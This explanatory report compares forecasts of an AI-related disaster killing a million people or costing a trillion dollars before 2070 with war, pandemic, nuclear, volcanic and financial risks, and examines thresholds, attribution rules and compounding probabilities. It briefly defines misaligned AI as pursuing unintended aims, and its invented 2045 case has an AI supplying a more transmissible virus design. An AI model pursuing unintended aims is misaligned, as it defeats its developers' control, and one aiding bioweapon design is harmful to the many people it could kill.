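# Catastrophic and existential risk from AI compared with other catastrophic risks to 2070

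## What counts as an AI disaster of a million deaths or a trillion dollars?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will cause at least as much harm as a large war or a pandemic. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. People might misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon. A system might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Software that runs hospitals, banks or power grids might fail. The most extreme outcome is human extinction, and much of the public argument has been about that alone. A disaster that killed a million people would fall far short of extinction but would still be one of the worst events in most people's lifetimes. Forecasters have started to estimate the chance of a disaster on that scale too.

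Users of Manifold, a website where anyone can post a question about the future and others bet on the answer, have bet on whether an "AI related disaster" will "kill a million people or cause $1T of damage before 2070". Their bets implied a 44 percent probability when *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around early 2025, compared the question with similar ones.

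Manifold is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a share that would pay 100 units costs 44, traders who think the event is more than 44 percent likely expect to profit by buying, and those who think it is less likely expect to profit by selling. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, and observers read that price as the crowd's probability. The usual currency on Manifold is mana, play money that users cannot cash out.

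The answer to the question is Yes if a disaster meets either the million-death threshold or the trillion-dollar threshold, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. The 44 percent estimate is for either outcome, so an estimate for a million deaths alone could only be the same or lower.

### From a million deaths to extinction

A million people is about 0.012 percent of the 8.3 billion now alive. The next level of severity is a global catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public, defines this as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Ten percent is now 830 million people, roughly 800 times the million-death threshold.

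Human extinction is only ten times larger again by death toll, but it differs in kind because nobody would be left to recover. Some studies set the threshold for extinction slightly above zero survivors. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, treated a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a similar number from a meta-analysis across species, in which the median estimate of the smallest population able to survive in the wild was 4,169. An existential catastrophe is a broader category with no fixed death toll, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

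Sources set different thresholds for a "catastrophic" risk. California's SB 53, which regulates the largest AI developers, sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, sets it at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of loss. This is the survey's top category, and it has no upper limit. The accompanying scale, MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, includes everything from a million deaths to an "existential threat to humanity", and from $100 billion to over $10 trillion of loss. An expert who gives a risk a 10 percent chance of catastrophe on that scale may therefore be thinking of a very expensive accident or of human extinction.

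### The exchange rate between deaths and dollars

Any threshold of the form "so many deaths or so many dollars" implies a price per life. For a million deaths or $1 trillion, that price is $1 million. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, used the same ratio in a question that reappears as Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which equates a thousand deaths with a billion dollars. Another Manifold market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, explicitly counts each death as $10 million. Published thresholds vary widely.

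| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| 2070 question, in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* | 1 million | $1 trillion | $1 million |
| Carlini's scale, on Manifold | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Billion-dollar incident, on Manifold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, in AGORA's copy | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million |
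| "Major harm event", Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The highest rate in the table is 20,000 times the lowest. When the implied price of a life is very high, as in the last row, almost any event that meets the dollar condition will also meet the death condition, so the dollar figure hardly matters. The dollar condition is easier to meet when the implied price is low, and most events that qualify will then do so because of their dollar losses.

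The 2070 question belongs to the second group. If a life is valued at $10 million, $1 trillion in damage is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the question's death threshold. A forecaster who thinks only about mass death will therefore set the probability too low.

Read literally, the "or" also has the odd result that a disaster that kills 600,000 people and does $600 billion of damage doesn't count, while a software failure that kills no one but costs $1 trillion does. The billion-dollar market avoids this by converting deaths into dollars and adding them to the damage, which brings the first disaster to $6.6 trillion. But no conversion settles every comparison. Saeri and colleagues concede that the entries at one level of their own scale may not be equivalent, and that "authoritarian lock-in", which they place at the same level as a million deaths, might belong nearer to 100 million.

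### Dollars of which year?

The 2070 question doesn't specify a price year, which makes a large difference over four decades. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, they will increase by a factor of 1.025^43, or about 2.9, over the 43 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2069. A loss of $1 trillion in late-2069 dollars would then be worth about $350 billion today. The figure is about $430 billion with 2 percent inflation and about $280 billion with 3 percent. If the trillion instead means today's dollars, a disaster at the end of the period would have to cost about $2.9 trillion in late-2069 dollars, assuming 2.5 percent inflation.

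If the trillion-dollar threshold is not adjusted for inflation, its real value falls every year, moving it further from the threshold of a million deaths. At $10 million per life in today's money, a trillion dollars is equivalent to 100,000 deaths now and to about 35,000 by the end of 2069. Question writers can avoid this by specifying the dollar year, as McCaslin and colleagues did in several of their questions with "in 2021 dollars" or "2022 USD". Without such a phrase, two forecasters who expect the same events can give different answers because only one of them adjusts for inflation.

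### Rules of attribution

Deciding which harms to attribute to AI is harder than setting a size threshold, and the people who write these questions have made four choices about attribution in quite different ways.

Definitions also differ on whether harm may add up over time. In the billion-dollar market on Manifold, only a single event counts. Carlini allowed harm to add up over three days. Under Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which also has a threshold of a million deaths, separate incidents from different AI systems add up if they fall within 365 days. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has the loosest rule. Its creator ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars may accumulate over the years, even if the fleet is safer than human drivers. For a question that runs to 2070, this choice alone can decide the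 answer. A million deaths over 43 years is about 23,000 a year, and a technology that billions of people use daily could cause that many without any single event that people would call a disaster. The word "disaster" in the 2070 question suggests one event, or one connected chain of events, but doesn't set a time limit.

Deaths and losses can also be direct or indirect. If an attack shuts down a power grid, some people die in the first hours when equipment stops, and more may die over the winter from cold and untreated illness. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* counts deaths that occur long afterwards, for instance from a poisoned atmosphere, using the best available estimate. The market behind the self-driving ruling has a stricter rule, which excludes diffuse effects such as worsening mental health unless an investigation ties a specific, countable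 toll to a specific system. For financial losses, the main dispute is whether to count falls in share prices. The billion-dollar market mostly excludes them, while the 2070 question does not expressly rule them out, according to a comment under the LessWrong post.

Rules also differ on whether a disaster counts if humans made the decisions and AI only assisted. The rogue-AI market excludes deaths from such decisions, and gives war as an example. In the billion-dollar market, a human may start the disaster if the AI does the planning. Telling an AI to cause havoc without giving details counts, but using it as a "research assistant" does not. In a comment on Manifold, that market's creator was also reluctant to blame AI for a bug in AI-written code that a human had reviewed and submitted. Carlini made the same distinction using the example of a bridge that collapses after an AI designed it.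 He considered the AI at fault if nobody checked the design, but not if an engineer signed off on it, in which case the engineer is at fault. Other rules count misuse in full. One market on harm before 2030, described in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, covers any disaster in which someone used AI capabilities, including in armed conflict.

The last choice is how much AI must have contributed. SB 53 sets the weakest standard, requiring only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. A stronger standard, often called a "but for" test, requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI. McCaslin and colleagues used a version of this test, counting events that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the year before. Several Manifold markets require AI to be the "main" or "primary" cause. This is a different test, since AI could be necessary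 for a disaster without being its main cause, and it is not always stricter.

Necessity also becomes easier to satisfy as AI spreads. By the 2060s, AI may be part of nearly every weapons programme, laboratory and bank, so a loose reading of "AI related" could include most large disasters. Experts who answered the Forecasting Research Institute survey already disagree about this. Some argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without AI. Others rejected the premise and treated the paths without AI as substantial risks of their own.

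### One pathogen under several rules

An invented case shows how much these choices matter. Two states are at war in 2045. Military scientists on one side ask an AI model to help them make a virus spread more easily, and it supplies a design that they could not have found themselves. They check the design, build the virus and release it on their government's orders. Three million people die within eighteen months, two million of them in countries that took no part in the war.

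The toll is three times the million-death threshold, but it does not count under the strict rules. The ten-million-death market is one of a series with the same rules for disasters of different sizes, and those rules exclude cases where an AI correctly followed an authorised human's orders. The rogue-AI market excludes war. In the billion-dollar market the answer is No because the model was a research assistant, but it would be Yes if the generals had told an AI system to cripple the enemy and left the method to it. McCaslin and colleagues ask about AI systems causing more than a million deaths within a year, and their question requires that the humans nominally in control did not intend those deaths. The attackers intended to kill their enemies, but the expert panel that judges the question would have to decide whether they also intended the two million deaths elsewhere.

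The pandemic does count under looser rules. The 2030 market's standard covers misuse and conflict, and Manifold's *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?* includes misuse if AI was a necessary cause. The pandemic also fits SB 53, which lists expert-level help with a biological weapon and sets a minimum death toll far below this one. The law exempts lawful activity of the US federal government, which could hardly cover a germ attack but might cover an accident in a permitted defensive programme. The pandemic also meets the "but for" test of McCaslin and colleagues, unless the virus was stored for two years between design and release, which would make the AI's involvement too early to count. The 2070 question resolves Yes on a plain reading of "AI related".

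This borderline case is plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for predicting extinction, commented under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* that such an event seemed most likely to come from people using AI weaker than superintelligence to build a pandemic, and then asked, "Would that even count?" Scrooge McDuck, the pseudonymous creator of the strict series, called synthetic plagues "a massive risk" in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* but admitted to having no answer yet to almost the same question. McDuck said that an obvious blunder by the laboratory's staff or a poor safety record would count against calling it an AI disaster, while a large AI role in making the disease infectious and deadly would count in favour. Forecasters who bet in that series are therefore betting partly on how its creator will rule.

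For the same size and date, the probability of an AI disaster is at least as high under loose rules for what counts as under strict ones. Some of the difference between published forecasts comes from differences in these rules.

### Exceedance and cumulative probability

Forecasts of disasters of different sizes can be compared using exceedance probability, the chance that a loss of at least a given size occurs within a given period. For example, prices in McDuck's series on Manifold ranged from 78 percent for at least 100 deaths before 2040 to 7 percent for at least a billion. Subtracting the probability for a larger size from the probability for a smaller one gives the chance that the worst event falls between them. If the chance of at least a million deaths is 25 percent and the chance of at least ten million is 18 percent, there is a 7 percent chance that the worst event kills at least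 a million people but fewer than ten million.

An exceedance curve can never rise with size, because every disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Prices in thinly traded markets sometimes break this rule. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found a price of 56 percent for at least 10,000 deaths and 55 percent for at least 1,000. An "or" question combines two curves, so the chance of both outcomes must be subtracted to avoid counting it twice. If the chance of a million deaths were 10 percent, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage 30 percent and the chance of both 8 percent, the chance of at least one would be 10 + 30 − 8 = 32 percent.

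The second piece turns a yearly risk into a risk over many years. If an event has probability p in any one year, the chance that a year passes without it is 1 − p, and the chance that n years in a row do so is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative probability of at least one event is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Over the 43 years to the end of 2069, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent compounds to about 4 percent, a risk of 1 percent to 35 percent, and a risk of 2 percent to 58 percent. Conversely, a price of 44 percent corresponds to a steady risk of about 1.3 percent a year.

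The formula assumes a steady risk, with p the same every year whatever happened in the years before. That may be tolerable for earthquakes, but AI systems change from one year to the next. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent for twenty years and 3 percent for the remaining 23. The cumulative risk is then about 51 percent, but an observer who had only the first twenty years to go on would probably have seen no disaster and estimated the risk as close to zero.

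Uncertainty about p also lowers the cumulative risk. If a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, the cumulative risk is equally likely to be zero or 58 percent, which averages to 29 percent. Applying the formula to the average yearly risk of 1 percent would give 35 percent, which is too high.

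## How likely are other causes to kill a million people before 2070?

Wars, pandemics and famines each killed at least a million people several times in the twentieth century. Natural disasters have done so much less often, and no asteroid or solar storm has done so in recorded history. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and kept every event that killed at least 0.1 percent of the people then alive. Of the 85 events that qualified, 33 were wars, 28 were famines, 15 were epidemics, six were episodes of forced labour and three were natural disasters.

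Early records are thin, so he calculated rates from 1500 onwards. Disasters that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity occurred at a rate of about 0.08 a year, or slightly less than one per decade. Today 0.1 percent of humanity is 8.3 million people, so disasters that kill at least a million should be at least as common. At 0.08 a year, the chance of at least one such disaster in the 43 years to the end of 2069 is 97 percent.

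Steinhardt counts one famine, one major war and two epidemics (including COVID-19) since 1950, compared with nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the fifty years before. Even the lower rate since 1950, four events in about 75 years, implies a 90 percent chance of another before 2070. Some disaster that kills a million people is likely with or without AI, and forecasters disagree mainly about how the risk divides between causes.

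### The Samotsvety forecasts

In October 2024 Samotsvety, a forecasting group, published the widest set of estimates for this threshold. Seven forecasters estimated how likely each of sixteen causes was to lead to more than a million direct deaths in any one of the next ten years. The last column below extends their figures to the end of 2069, assuming constant risk, by raising the chance of a decade without such a disaster to the power of 4.3.

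| Cause | Chance in ten years | Range | Chance by end of 2069, at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18–40% | 68% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% | 66% |
| The unexpected | 21% | 15–30% | 64% |
| Third world war | 12% | 5–40% | 42% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% | 36% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% | 10% |
| Unintentional biological or chemical harm | 2.4% | 0.8–10% | 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% | 9% |
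| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2–2% | 4% |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05–3% | 4% |
| Financial crisis | 0.59% | 0.2–2% | 2.5% |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066–0.71% | 0.9% |
| Shutdown of a simulated universe | 0.13% | 0.001–3% | 0.6% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | none given | 0.09% |
| Alien invasion | 0.00014% | 0.00000025–0.1% | 0.0006% |
| Exotic physics, such as vacuum decay | under 0.000001% | none given | under 0.000005% |

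An event counts under every cause that fits it, so the rows can't be added together. Samotsvety's example is a biological weapon that an AI invents and an army uses in a third world war, which would count under all three headings. The 10 percent for AI therefore partly overlaps with the 23 percent for war. One forecaster gave a 40 percent chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years, with a 60 percent chance of a war this deadly if it arrives and 25 percent if it doesn't. Those figures imply a 39 percent chance of such a war, about the top of the range, and well over half of that comes from the scenario with superintelligence.

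The figures for volcanoes, solar storms, asteroids and exotic physics come from simple models. For the other causes, the group combined individual forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low forecasts more influence than an ordinary average does. The choice of method makes little difference for pandemics, where the six forecasts ran from 10 to 30 percent, but a large difference for AI. The six AI forecasts were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent. Their ordinary average is 17 percent, while the group's method gives just under 10 percent.

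The group's test is stricter than the million-death threshold in the 2070 question because it has a one-year limit. The forecasters estimated that the war in Ukraine had killed about 200,000 people in two years and the Rwandan genocide about 800,000 in a hundred days, so neither would count. A war that killed 400,000 people a year for three years would also fail the test, despite killing 1.2 million. Without the one-year limit, the chances of a million deaths must be somewhat higher than those in the table.

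### Pandemics

Samotsvety counts four pandemics that killed at least a million people in the past hundred years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS, and COVID-19. The 1918 influenza falls just outside that window. Four in a hundred years gives a 33.5 percent chance of at least one per decade. The forecasters lowered this to 22 percent because medicine has improved and health authorities learned from COVID-19. Some of them also saw reasons for a higher estimate, such as the spread of H5N1 bird flu and the likelihood that many people would refuse restrictions next time.

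Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues put the risk about twice as high in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They simulated outbreaks of influenza and new coronaviruses in a model of the world's population that includes travel, medical care and control measures. Each simulation starts with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, such as how well the affected countries are prepared. The simulations make up 100,000 versions of the next year, and they estimate the probability of a pandemic of a given size as the share of those versions in which one begins.

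By this method, a respiratory pandemic that kills at least a million people has a 6.3 percent chance of starting in any year. If that risk stays constant, the chance of at least one such pandemic is 48 percent over ten years, 80 percent over 25 years and 94 percent by the end of 2069. For pandemics that kill at least ten million, the annual chance is 4.2 percent, and the chance of at least one by the end of 2069 is 84 percent.

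The historical rate is lower, at about 3.7 percent a year. Four respiratory pandemics have each killed at least a million people since 1918, counting that year's influenza. Madhav and colleagues argue that the risk has risen since then because viruses now jump from animals to people more often and air travel spreads them faster. They regard their own estimates as a lower bound because these exclude laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and diseases like HIV.

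The main reason for doubt is that the estimate depends heavily on severity, which varies enormously between outbreaks. *Global health 2050*, a report that draws on the same model, counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19. Only two of these six are on Samotsvety's list of million-death pandemics, so a model that slightly overestimated how deadly typical outbreaks are would greatly overstate the risk.

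*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* raises a related objection to another estimate, by Bernstein and colleagues, of 3.3 million outbreak deaths in an average year. That estimate includes the 1918 influenza, which struck before antibiotics existed and raises the average almost tenfold. The objection matters less for the chance of a pandemic killing a million people than for estimates of average deaths or of pandemics that kill tens of millions, because the pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2020 each killed at least a million people after antibiotics became available.

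### War

Samotsvety's forecasters started from different records of war and reached similar figures. One counted two events in a century, the world wars. Another used death rates from 1400 to 2000, which gave a 21.5 percent chance per decade. Much of the present concern is about Taiwan, and one forecaster put the chance of a sufficiently deadly war over the island at 20 percent, then added 5 percent for all other wars.

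These figures would be too high if the world had become permanently more peaceful after 1945. Steinhardt thinks American dominance probably explains the fall in major wars, and that this protection may now be weakening. Or the risk may never have fallen. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reports that 62 percent of simulated histories with a constant risk of war included a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one since the Second World War. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) also finds that data on 565 conflicts over two thousand years are inconsistent with a decline.

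These results mean that eighty years without a world war are weak evidence of safety. They don't prove that the risk is unchanged, because large wars are so rare that a real decline could take many more decades to show up in the statistics. In the constant-risk model, there is a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million), or about one such war every 161 years.

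### How the odds fall as the death toll rises

The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed about 2,100 times as many. Statisticians call the distribution of war deaths heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far larger than typical ones and their probability falls only slowly with size. By contrast, a country's road deaths may be a fifth higher than usual in some years, but they are never a thousand times higher.

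For the larger wars, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives a power law with an exponent of 1.53. The chance that a war kills at least x people in battle is then proportional to

x^(−0.53).

A tenfold increase in the death toll divides the chance by 10^0.53, or about 3.4. The Second World War's battle deaths were 16.6 times the one-million threshold, and 16.6^0.53 is about 4.4. Wars with at least a million battle deaths should therefore be 4.4 times as frequent as wars as deadly as the Second World War, or one every 36 years instead of one every 161 years. The table below applies the same rule to other death tolls and shows the results alongside the pandemic estimates.

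| Death toll | War between states, chance per year | Respiratory pandemic, chance per year (Madhav and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| At least 10 million | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| At least 25 million | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| At least 100 million | 0.2% | 0.6% |

A risk of 2.7 percent a year compounds to 69 percent by the end of 2069, close to the 68 percent from Samotsvety's forecast. The agreement is partly luck. The power law counts deaths over a whole war rather than a single year, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but it also leaves out civilian deaths and civil wars, which makes it harder.

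In the pandemic column, by contrast, the chance falls by only a third when the threshold rises from one million deaths to ten million, but by a factor of seven when it rises from ten million to a hundred million. A respiratory virus that escapes early control can spread to most of the world, so few large pandemics stop just above a million deaths.

Other hazards follow similar patterns. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports an exponent of 1.48 for natural and industrial disasters combined, which means that a disaster ten times deadlier is about three times rarer. Among Steinhardt's catastrophes, those that killed at least 1 percent of humanity were four times rarer than those that killed at least 0.1 percent. Above 1 percent, the decline is steeper, and a catastrophe ten times deadlier is about ten times rarer.

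Averages are a poor guide to the risk because death tolls are heavy-tailed. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics from 429 BC onwards, each with more than a thousand deaths. The median death toll was 76,000, but a few enormous plagues raised the mean to 4.9 million. The tail they fitted is so heavy that the mean would be infinite if death tolls had no upper limit. After allowing for the limit set by world population, they put the expected toll of an epidemic with more than 200,000 deaths at 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million for such epidemics in the historical record. Historical averages tend to be too low because a record of a few dozen large events usually contains too few of the very worst.

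*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) disputes the power law. It reports that a truncated log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster, fits the same epidemics equally well or better. The choice of distribution could change the estimated probability of an epidemic that kills hundreds of millions of people by a large factor. It matters much less for an epidemic that kills a million, since many on the list killed more than that.

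### Nuclear war

No nuclear attack has killed a million people, so forecasts of one rest on judgement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey on the subject, carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Respondents, who included 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two.

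The median estimate was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 percent.

Respondents with low estimates pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that leaders have strong reasons to avoid retaliation. Some added that 10 million deaths would probably require attacks on several major cities. Those with higher estimates mentioned current conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control treaties.

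Respondents also considered how particular events before 2030 would change their forecasts. The median expert thought fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people would roughly triple the risk, and gave it a 5 percent chance of happening. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 percent chance, and thought it would slightly more than double the risk. A deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, was expected to quadruple the risk.

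If the risk stayed constant, the two groups' medians would roughly double by 2070, to about 10 percent and 2 percent. A million nuclear deaths would be more likely than 10 million, since a limited exchange could kill several million people. Samotsvety made no separate nuclear forecast, but it put the chance of a third world war at 12 percent per decade. That is about 23 percent over twenty years, far above either median in the nuclear survey. Samotsvety may expect most such wars to remain conventional, or it may simply be more pessimistic than the two groups.

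These judgements are uncertain. Williams and colleagues cite a 2005 poll of 79 security specialists whose median forecast was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that was the likelier outcome even if the forecast was right. Williams and colleagues' own survey had few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most dangerous rivalries are.

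### Famine and climate change

Famine was once a common cause of mass death but has become much rarer. The last one on Steinhardt's list, the Great Chinese Famine, ended in 1961. He thinks the decline plausibly reflects better food production and storage, and he hopes it will last. His threshold was equivalent to about 3 million deaths by 1961, so his list leaves out any later famine that killed between one and three million people.

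Samotsvety also did not get round to forecasting famine. A crude substitute is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. For an event that has not occurred in 65 years, the rule gives a 39 percent chance of at least one in the next 43. This is probably too high for peacetime famines of the size on Steinhardt's list, because the rule does not account for improvements in farming and trade. A war or a large volcanic eruption could still destroy enough crops to cause famines of that size.

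Three Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of climate change killing a million people within a year at 1, 3 and 5 percent per decade. Its past frequency is unclear because changes in climate have usually killed through other disasters. Steinhardt notes, for example, that cold weather and failed harvests weakened Europe's population before the Black Death. One of the forecasters cited a World Health Organization estimate of 250,000 additional deaths a year by 2050. That is a quarter of the group's threshold, but it would reach a million in four years if deaths were counted across years.

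The 2.5 percent estimate could be too high because many pessimistic studies assume little adaptation. It could also be too low, since drought and migration might start wars that would count under both headings. The assumption of constant risk is doubtful here too, because the climate of the 2060s will probably be hotter than today's.

### Volcanoes, asteroids and solar storms

Tambora's eruption in 1815 is the most recent that might kill a million people if it happened today. Samotsvety suggests that an eruption in 536 probably did kill that many. From the historical record, its forecasters first guessed that three to ten eruptions in the past two thousand years would kill at least a million people if they happened today, which gives a chance of 1.5 to 5 percent per decade.

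They then estimated the risk from the size of eruptions, using the volcanic explosivity index, which runs from 0 to 8. Magnitude 6 eruptions happen every 50 to 100 years, but few occur near a large city that could not be evacuated in time. Magnitude 7 eruptions happen every 500 to 1,000 years and can disrupt a much wider area. Together, eruptions of these two sizes gave a risk of only 0.1 to 0.5 percent per decade. The published 1 percent is a compromise between the two methods. Most of the risk comes from the larger eruptions, and nobody has observed how they affect modern food supplies.

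No asteroid is known to have killed a million people. In 1908 an object 50 to 60 metres across flattened forest near the Tunguska river in Siberia, but it killed only three people because so few lived there. Samotsvety assumed one such impact every 300 years, with a 0.3 percent chance of hitting a sufficiently dense city, which gives a 0.01 percent chance per decade of a million deaths. It added another 0.01 percent for objects about 100 metres across, assuming people would deflect two out of three. The estimate leaves out larger asteroids because they are rarer and easier to detect. That is reasonable for a threshold of a million deaths, but would be a serious omission in an estimate of extinction risk.

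Solar storms are dangerous mainly because they could damage power grids and satellites. The strongest on record, the Carrington event of 1859, happened before power grids existed. Estimates of the chance of another storm that strong in the next decade range from 0.7 percent, based on the pattern of recent storms, to 11.3 percent, based on Laplace's rule. The chance that such a storm would kill a million people is far more uncertain, and Samotsvety considers anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 possible. That uncertainty accounts for most of the thousandfold range in the table.

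### Extending the AI forecast to 2070

Centuries of records give some support to the assumption that the risks of wars and pandemics are constant, though there is no comparable record for AI. The war and pandemic figures of 68 and 66 percent could still be wrong because diplomacy, medicine and travel change, but those changes have rarely altered the risk tenfold within a few decades.

Steinhardt points out that many new technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe on the scale he considers, which is a reason to expect the same of AI. He still thinks AI will raise the rate of such catastrophes, because it shares features with the causes that have killed the most people. It can copy itself and adapt, as pathogens do, and many AI systems may be able to act together, as armies do. For disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, he starts with a base rate of 5 percent over 25 years and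 adds 10 percentage points for AI.

Samotsvety's six AI forecasters also disagree widely, which the forecast of 36 percent by 2070 does not show. If each forecast is extended to 2070 at constant risk, the results range from 4 to 89 percent and average 46 percent. Some of the forecasters, however, do not expect the risk to stay constant. One gave a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70 percent chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrived and a 20 percent chance if it did not. That makes 40 percent overall (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2), more than two thirds of which comes from the case where superintelligence arrives within ten years.

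The risk could therefore be concentrated in a few years. One comment in the Samotsvety post cites forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and assumes that half of this century's AI catastrophes would come by 2035. If million-death disasters followed that pattern, a 10 percent risk in the first decade would imply only about 20 percent for the whole century. If superintelligence arrives in the 2040s, most of the danger could come after the decade the group forecast, and 36 percent could be far too low.

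## What other events cost a trillion dollars?

The Second World War, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 each cost the world economy trillions of dollars. No earthquake, storm or flood has come close to destroying a trillion dollars' worth of property. Recent disasters have cost more than a trillion dollars mainly because people stopped working, travelling or lending.

### Four kinds of cost

Published estimates of a disaster's cost may measure any of four things. Destroyed property is valued at the price of repairing or replacing buildings, machines and goods. Lost output is the gap between what an economy produced and what it would have produced without the disaster, usually added up over several years. Government spending includes relief, rebuilding and the cost of fighting a war. The money value of lives reflects how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

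Adding all four together counts some losses twice. If a government rebuilds a bridge, the bridge is counted under both property and spending. If it pays people to stay at home, the money passes from taxpayers to workers, and the work they didn't do is already counted as lost output.

Property damage can be a small part of a disaster's total cost. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. They attribute $42 billion of that to property damage and $14 billion to loss of life, but most of it to a "fear factor" that changed how consumers behaved.

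The 2070 question does not specify which of these costs count towards "$1T of damage". If damage means only destroyed property, COVID-19 would not qualify, although it cost more than ten times the threshold in lost output. Under that definition, there are hardly any precedents apart from the world wars.

### COVID-19 under each measure

| Measure | Place and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | World, 2020–24 | $13.8 trillion |
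| Government support | World, as of 2021 | $16 trillion |
| Value of lives lost | World, 2020–22 | $29.4 trillion |
| Lost output | United States, 2020–23 | $14 trillion |
| Lost output, deaths and illness combined | United States, early forecast | $16 trillion |
| Long COVID | World, each year | $1 trillion |

The $13.8 trillion is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) projection cited by Agarwal, Farrar and colleagues (2022) in *A Global Strategy to Manage the Long-Term Risks of COVID-19*. A year earlier the IMF had put the loss for the same period at $15 trillion, as Derhally (2021) reported in *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says*. In *Pandemic divergence*, Levy Yeyati and Filippini added up the expected losses over a longer period, from 2020 to 2030, and arrived at more than $40 trillion, or about half of a year's global output.

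Lost output also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Yicai Global compared actual world output with the IMF's forecast of October 2019. Output was 6 percent below the forecast in 2020 and 3.5 percent below it in 2021, and by 2023 the yearly gaps added up to more than 17 percent of a year's output. This method counts every departure from the forecast as an effect of the pandemic, including any that the war in Ukraine caused from 2022 on.

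The American estimate is hard to reconcile with the global one. A team of economists and policy researchers, writing in Fortune (2023) and the Los Angeles Times (2023), put lost output in the United States at $14 trillion, slightly more than the IMF's figure for the whole world. According to the Center for Global Development's *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays*, low- and middle-income countries bore nearly two-thirds of the global loss. That leaves about $5 trillion for all rich countries, roughly a third of the team's figure for the United States alone. The team forecast four years of losses from the first two and a half years of data, so its figure may be too high. Even a third of that figure would be several times the trillion-dollar threshold.

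Governments spent $16 trillion on support, and central banks expanded their balance sheets by another $7.5 trillion, according to IMF figures in GCC Business News. The central banks received assets in return, so their share is not a cost in the same sense. The spending also reduced the loss of output. The IMF thought the 2020 recession could have been three times worse without swift action by policymakers.

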